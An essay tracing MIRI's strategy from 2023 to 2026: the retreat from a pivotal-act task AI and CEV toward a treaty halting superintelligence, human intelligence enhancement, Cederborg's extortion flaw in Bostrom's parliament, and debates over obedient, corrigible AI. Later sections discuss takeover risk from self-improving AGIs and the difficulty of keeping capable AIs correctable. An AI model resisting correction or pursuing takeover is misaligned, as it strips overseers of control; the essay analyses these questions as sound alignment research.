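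*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises a problem that would remain even with an honest AI. Nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent philosopher should currently be uncertain about what values are. An AI trained to be sure of its makers' idea of good values might judge poorly whether that idea is right, and an AI that keeps the question open might reach conclusions its makers didn't intend. The author has therefore become less hopeful that AIs will be both aligned and highly competent at philosophy, but is still unsure how much weight to give the argument. The argument applies directly to any plan to have AI finish the theory of CEV.

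Help from AI doesn't clearly favor Porter's order over Bensinger's either. An AI that can do good work on CEV can probably do the same on strawberry alignment, so it raises *T* and *L* as well as *N*. It raises *N* most if the theory is the main obstacle, and least if the main obstacle is getting an AI to adopt the goal.

Porter has continued with the theory. In *A research agenda for the final year* (2026), he supposed that humanity might lose control to AI within the year and asked what he should work on. He chose three questions: what fundamentally exists, including consciousness; what the correct ethics is; and what both would amount to inside an AI. One commenter called the plan "approximately hopeless" and recommended lobbying, which they considered very unlikely to work but more promising. Another defended the research because any progress would still be useful if the year was not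 the last. A third thought it was a mistake to write down an AI's values at all, and said the hard part was getting an AI to care about what people care about, because it could then learn what those things are for itself.

Porter compared the choice to deciding which miracle to aim for, a political one that halts AI or a scientific one that solves the problem in time. He didn't know which was more likely, but the scientific one felt "more thinkable" to him, partly because he knew the scientific world better.

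Later that year Porter had too little time to continue alone, so he had AI write a set of papers on ideas like CEV in simplified imaginary worlds. *Final research agenda #3* quotes a summary by the papers' primary author, an AI that Porter calls Sol High. According to the summary, the work had yet to turn an abstract mathematical scheme into something that could constrain a real AI. Porter, who had not yet found time to read the papers closely, wondered how far a well-funded laboratory could take such a program, and added that its human overseers would have to decide whether they agreed with what their AIs were telling them.

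## From a first task AI to a halt and smarter humans (2023–2026)

Porter and Bensinger disagreed about what the first AGI should do, but both plans required someone to align it. By the end of 2023, MIRI thought successful alignment so unlikely that it no longer looked to AI to end the danger. It wanted governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people with enhanced intelligence would one day work on the alignment problem.

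In 2017 MIRI started a new, engineering-heavy program of alignment research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, and late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out "through hard work alone".

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change of course in the 2024 strategy update. Until recently, he wrote, MIRI had put much more hope in "some AI-alignment-mediated solution to AGI proliferation", meaning a pivotal act. Since then, it had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected, and made it more plausible that AGI needed few or no new ideas. In a fall 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate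 of nine years until AGI, although one said 52.

MIRI had meanwhile become a little more hopeful about governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, where the majority leader began by asking everyone how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. MIRI had not expected politicians to take the question so seriously so soon.

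MIRI still thought that policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan looked worse. In the notation of the 2022 dispute, MIRI had lowered its estimate of *T*, the chance that developers align a task AI and use it to end the danger, until even a difficult treaty looked better. The older argument for starting with a limited task still holds, because it compares two uses of an AI that people can align. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the update, preferring to focus on technical research that could persuade government scientists and the heads of AI laboratories.

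In a LessWrong comment, a former believer in the old plan, probably Bensinger, describes the change. A critic had objected that using AI to end the risk period meant imposing one's will on others by force. The commenter replied that the pivotal acts he usually had in mind didn't involve physically interfering with anyone. He had pictured an aligned AGI helping people develop fast whole-brain emulation, and the emulated people then building "fully aligned CEV AI". With enough of a lead, the emulations or the CEV system might use honest argument to persuade the world to step back from danger.

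But he now considered all this fairly moot, because he thought alignment was not tractable enough for anyone to be attempting it. He wanted people to "hit the brakes on AI" and work on human enhancement until some future generation could handle the problem. The critic would still have considered force if persuasion failed. The commenter asked how anyone would know persuasion had failed before it was too late to try something else.

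### A treaty in place of a pivotal act

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one the team prefers, governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of restricting dangerous AI development, and then use it to halt work on the most advanced systems. An off switch was already MIRI's fallback in 2024, in case governments weren't yet willing to halt development.

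In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to halt dangerous advances until AI development can continue without risks such as human extinction. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft bans AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires developers to report runs above 10²² and get approval for them. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the limit is less than a tenth of that. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

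A fixed limit on computing becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. If efficiency doubled every year, after ten years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes about 10²⁷. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis. The restriction on research is probably harder to enforce than the limit on computing, because a few people can do it without a building full of chips. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers and on American and Chinese intelligence agencies.

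Yudkowsky's "burn all GPUs" would have required an AI that could find chips all over the world. The treaty gives a similar job to inspectors, who have an easier start because NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds. This doesn't require an aligned AI, so the treaty avoids the technical problem that made MIRI's earlier strategy fail. But the treaty requires two rival governments to agree on almost everything important, since the council in charge decides by consensus.

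Under the draft, signatories may also carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence there and other methods have failed. They must limit the harm to others, explain their reasons publicly and end the attacks once the work stops. Critch had objected to a single laboratory forcing a huge change on the world, which would frighten its rivals into racing. An open agreement between the two leading countries eases much of that fear, but a country outside it could still face an attack on its data centers.

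MIRI writes that the halt is meant to give the world "breathing room" to improve global coordination, protect critical infrastructure and study how to design superhuman minds safely. In 2004, Yudkowsky had hoped that a CEV system would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", but MIRI now wants that space to come before anyone builds a superintelligence.

MIRI's summary includes no test for when the halt should end. Bourgon had written in 2024 that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to go on. The draft treaty requires both the United States and China to agree to fundamental changes, so either could block even a well-prepared attempt at CEV. Either could also leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, so the halt might end because a government lost patience. Whoever then built the first superintelligence would have no obligation to wait for a reflection or to consult anyone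 about its goals.

### Smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that present-day researchers could use a long halt to solve alignment. According to the 2024 update, both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading human minds, and then let the smarter people work out alignment. Bourgon presented this as their personal view and added that others at MIRI had different levels of hope about it.

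He also gave a practical reason for the idea, which he credited to Soares. It is hard for a regulator to judge whether a new AI is safe, but much easier to judge whether an enhancement has worked, and the risks of enhancement are far lower. Enhancement could give people some of the benefits of an aligned AGI without anyone having to certify one.

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. One page of its online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, argues that alignment is probably solvable but that people can't yet tell when they have solved it. It compares them to alchemists, who sincerely believed that they were learning to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do this, as nuclear physicists now do, ought to feel different from mistakenly believing you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Their mistake did not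 kill everyone, so chemists could go on learning from failure, but nobody could do that after a failure with superintelligence.

Some people need fewer failures than others. Einstein worked out general relativity by thinking hard about a little evidence, long before anyone could observe satellite clocks drifting as his theory predicts. People a step or two beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice whenever they were rationalizing. They would still make mistakes, but they might stop expecting an idea to work when it won't. A team with only one critical try needs that ability.

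Many AI researchers would rather get this help from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve a problem that has defeated the best researchers would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no way to check its solution. Humans are "pre-aligned", because even the most intelligent have the same basic motives as everyone else. A LessWrong commenter called enhancement a worse version of OpenAI's plan to have AI do the alignment research. Another replied that enhancement raises the intelligence of people who already mean well, which is a problem in biology, while OpenAI's plan tries to give good intentions to an AI that is already smart.

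A third commenter objected that if people can become much more intelligent without their values going wrong, values may be sturdier than MIRI thinks, and an AI might also keep good values as it improves. That would follow if the enhancement were enormous, but the supplement's proposal is much more modest. It calls for people who are smart enough to design an aligned superintelligence but still have ordinary human brains and emotions. If they stay kind, that is weak evidence that a machine that never had a human brain would too.

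Uploading is riskier in this respect than biological enhancement. One reader of the 2024 update feared that even the nicest person, once uploaded, made superintelligent and left to think for millions of subjective years, might accidentally destroy everyone. Another suggested uploading many people and enhancing them slowly together, so that none of them got far ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares also want the enhancement to be slow, and the people to be visibly altruistic and work in a well-designed institution. They concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. The moral hazard of a Task AGI therefore now lies with the enhanced researchers and whoever selects them.

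The greatest difficulty with human enhancement is how long it would take. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have spoken with biotechnology researchers who see promising near-term approaches, but they remain very uncertain whether the plan would work. It would need a large number of enhanced researchers and then years or decades of work, which is too slow to help humanity survive 2028 or 2032, so they insist that a shutdown come first. If enhancement worked only on embryos, the researchers would also need twenty years or more to grow up. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a 67% chance of lasting twenty years and a 45% chance of lasting forty.

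A commenter in the discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* accepted that dramatic enhancement was possible but saw no way to get enough time for it. They could "barely see a route to a ban", and saw no route to one thorough enough to stop reckless groups from building AGI within ten or twenty years. After the 2024 update, someone else had argued that the difficulty of getting time was a reason to start enhancement research at once, because a temporary pause would do much more good if there were already a community of experienced researchers.

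Enhancement is also less central to MIRI's strategy than to Yudkowsky's and Soares's hopes. They call it the most promising of several possible uses of a halt. They are happy to work with people who reject it, and would wait to debate whether to ban or subsidize it until the immediate danger has passed. MIRI's summary of the draft treaty doesn't mention enhancement.

### The flaw in the parliament

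CEV itself was a good example of careful people missing an error. Cederborg had shown that Bostrom's parliament, in which a random delegate becomes dictator if the talks fail, would let a 1% minority that wants a hell for everyone else gain control of the entire future through extortion.

A little algebra shows how the extortion works. Let *p* be the share of people who want hell, and let hell be *H* times as bad as a good future is good. If the talks fail, everyone else can expect

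(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × *H*

They will give up everything once this falls to zero, which happens when *H* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. For a group of 1% the threshold is 99, so a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good is just enough. A less terrible threat still gains the group something. If *H* is 50, the majority can expect 0.49, and if the value of the future is proportional to the resources they keep, they would give up as much as 51% of those resources to avoid the lottery. A group of only 0.1% with *H* at 100 could get about 10%, roughly a hundred times its share of the population.

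Cederborg (2025) stresses in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the worse the harm somebody wants to do, the more power they get. The AI can't dismiss the threat as a bluff, since these people really want everyone else to suffer. The 1% figure isn't absurd. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guessed that sadism outweighs empathy in about 1% of people, even when they are under no pressure. Extrapolation might change some of these people's minds, but the scheme fails if it doesn't change enough of them.

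The obvious repairs also have problems. One would let delegates propose only actions that make nobody worse off, which rules out hell. But among billions of people, anything a superintelligence does, including nothing, will make life worse for somebody, so the delegates would have no permitted options. Another would replace the random dictator with majority rule, which removes the tiny group's advantage. But a united 51% who would mildly enjoy seeing the others suffer could then have the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. In ordinary politics the risk of civil war would deter them, but the minority could not fight a superintelligence.

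Cederborg also examines an AI that scores every option according to each person's wishes, rescales each person's scores to have the same variance (a measure of spread), and adds them up. This method gives control to anyone with a sufficiently extreme obsession, even though it sounds fair. His example is Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally worthless.

With *N* options, rescaling puts Bob's favorite about √*N* points above all the others. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the rest, the gap between the two groups is only 2 points. If eight billion such people oppose Bob, their gaps total 16 billion points, so he outvotes them all once there are more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. A superintelligence would have far more. For example, it might choose how many votes, from 0 to 10²⁰, to give each person's representative in a successor AI, and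 two representatives alone allow more than 10⁴⁰ combinations.

Cederborg thinks these are all versions of one problem. An AI that does what a group wants will also have goals for each member, such as an ordinary man he calls Steve. If Steve has no real influence over the AI's goals for him, he has good reason to oppose the project, because a clever AI can get around whatever protections he has. Cederborg argues that no AI built to serve a group as a whole can give each person that influence.

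Cederborg's argument about majorities is weaker against CEV as Yudkowsky described it in 2004. That version gives strong wishes more weight and requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, so the 49% could probably stop the 51%. Yudkowsky accepted only the narrower criticism of the random dictator. But a rule that lets a determined minority block things still needs a default for when people can't agree, and Cederborg's examples show how easily a reasonable-looking default can lead to disaster.

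Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that anyone who could not reliably see this problem and "scream about it", potentially including him, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that "CEV probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even if they had a long time to deliberate. By baseline humans he meant people without enhancement.

That goes well beyond his position in the 2010s. The second AI in his old plan could be a CEV system because the first would have given the builders safety and time. He now thought the builders also had to be smarter. On this view, a halt without human enhancement is a poor route to CEV, however long it lasts.

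The evidence for such a strong conclusion is mixed. Cederborg is presumably a baseline human and found the flaw by ordinary argument, which suggests that having more people check the proposals would help. But the reference to Bostrom's parliament was on a widely read page for years before anyone persuaded Yudkowsky to add a warning. This was also one of the simpler parts of CEV, involving no difficult psychology or computer science, and nobody knows how many similar flaws remain in the harder parts.

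Cederborg draws a different lesson from it. He wants people to analyze possible goals for a superintelligence now, because shutting down competing projects might not provide much time to do it later. He thinks this work is useful even if nobody finds a good goal, because it can stop someone from building an AI with a bad one.

### What is left of the endpoint

Yudkowsky and Soares still want superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, another page of the supplement, that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. The 2024 update expresses a similar view for MIRI. MIRI began as the Singularity Institute, which tried to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible, but its home page now calls for delaying it "for as long as necessary".

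MIRI's 2026 summary of the treaty does not mention CEV. Neither does the supplement's page on enhancement, which says the smarter researchers are supposed to build superintelligences that are "truly aligned and stable" but does not specify what goal those superintelligences should have. Both would have been natural places to mention CEV if it were still an official long-term goal.

One possible reason for this silence is that a treaty has to appeal to governments that agree on very little, and a proposal about humanity's final goals would make it harder to sign. Soares had already left CEV out of the main text of an essay in 2022 because of how people react to it. Yudkowsky and Soares may also now think the choice should be left to people smarter than themselves, which would follow from the 2023 note. None of this amounts to giving up CEV, but MIRI no longer publicly commits anyone to it.

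People around MIRI have said more about CEV. A LessWrong commenter, relying on an entry in the site's encyclopedia, wrote that Yudkowsky had disavowed CEV almost immediately. The entry said he considered it obsolete soon after publishing it in 2004. Another commenter replied that he had not disavowed it and had only warned against trying it first, and defended CEV as an obvious point of agreement about how to share the gains from AI fairly. The first commenter withdrew the claim. Habryka edited the entry on April 17, 2026, and it no longer says that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete.

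The day after editing the entry, Habryka, who doesn't speak for MIRI, published *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, which drew more than a hundred comments. So people still argue about CEV in 2026, but mostly as a way to think about what a person would want on reflection.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong essay from June 2026, tries to connect enhancement with the old endpoint. It proposes using brain-computer interfaces to make carefully chosen people smarter. These people would then carry out a pivotal act themselves and protect a long reflection for everyone else. The essay argues for using people on the grounds that they can observe and correct their own motives, and that better tools would let them do so more reliably as they became smarter.

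The essay openly acknowledges the dangers of enhancement. It describes a patient who found that an electrode in her brain gave her erotic pleasure and kept pressing the button until she neglected everything else. Someone who can edit their own mind might fall into a similar trap, or a less obvious one such as caring less about outsiders. The essay suggests choosing people with long records of helping others, interviewing their friends and relatives, and enhancing them in groups.

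One commenter thought this missed the most important quality, a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice when there was nothing to gain. The commenter argued that kindness alone might lead someone to conclude that it is best to replace existing people with happier ones, which a promise to protect existing people would rule out. The commenter also suggested that anyone who modifies their mind should leave behind an earlier version of themselves with the power to undo the change. A reply conceded that there was no principled way to select for such commitment, and named Yudkowsky as the one person who had shown it. Neither the essay nor the discussion mentions anyone else from MIRI or any view MIRI has of the plan.

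The essay also argues that a reflection probably can't be neutral. A generation that grows up without war will have different values from one that has known it, so choosing to extrapolate a peaceful society already influences the answer. The essay still calls for a long reflection that changes people's culture as little as possible, and predicts that this would probably produce very good values.

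### Obedience as the goal

Some researchers would make obedience the target rather than a safeguard while pursuing another one. Max Harms of MIRI has proposed building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible, so that correcting it wouldn't interfere with any other goal. Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, argued in 2024 that the first AGI will probably follow instructions, and that this is easier to achieve than good values. If such an AI starts to go wrong, the people in charge can tell it to stop.

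Barnett supported Herd with an economic argument. He asked readers to imagine a version of GPT-4 that did whatever was best for humanity instead of helping the person paying for it. Few people would buy it, so companies have little reason to build anything like a CEV system. This is a good prediction of what companies will sell, but it gives no reason to think the result will be good for everyone.

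Herd himself saw the main danger of AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves, which is that only one owner needs to tell theirs to take over the world before somebody else's does. He thought that if everyone had such an AGI, "we are all dead". Barnett expected competition to continue indefinitely, as it always has among people and companies, with no single AI able to defeat all the others. Herd answered that people have roughly similar abilities, while an AGI may be able to increase its own. He compared this to a game of chess in which a player can use a move to give the pieces new powers, so experience with ordinary chess is a poor guide.

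Letting only a few people control an obedient AI brings back the problem CEV was supposed to solve. The commenter who guessed at the number of sadists also expected that rivalry will probably leave "someone fairly power-hungry" in charge of the future if people solve alignment. Even decent owners may use an obedient AI badly. Another commenter doubted that telling an AI to be truthful would make foolish people wise, because they can still ask for the answer they want to hear. Protecting the world might also require unpleasant measures that most owners would never order.

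Obedience also has the technical weaknesses that MIRI found in its work on the shutdown button, and Yudkowsky argued that training an AI to be capable works against training it to defer. Making corrigibility the only goal removes the conflict with other goals, but only if training produces that goal. Herd agreed that an AI with good values that acted on its own judgment would be better, and said he had always thought that winning would look like this. But he didn't expect anyone to launch one while they could keep an obedient AI under their own control. The best outcome he could imagine on that path was for the major governments to outlaw further AGI and use the AGIs they already had to enforce the ban, an arrangement he admitted was "creepy".
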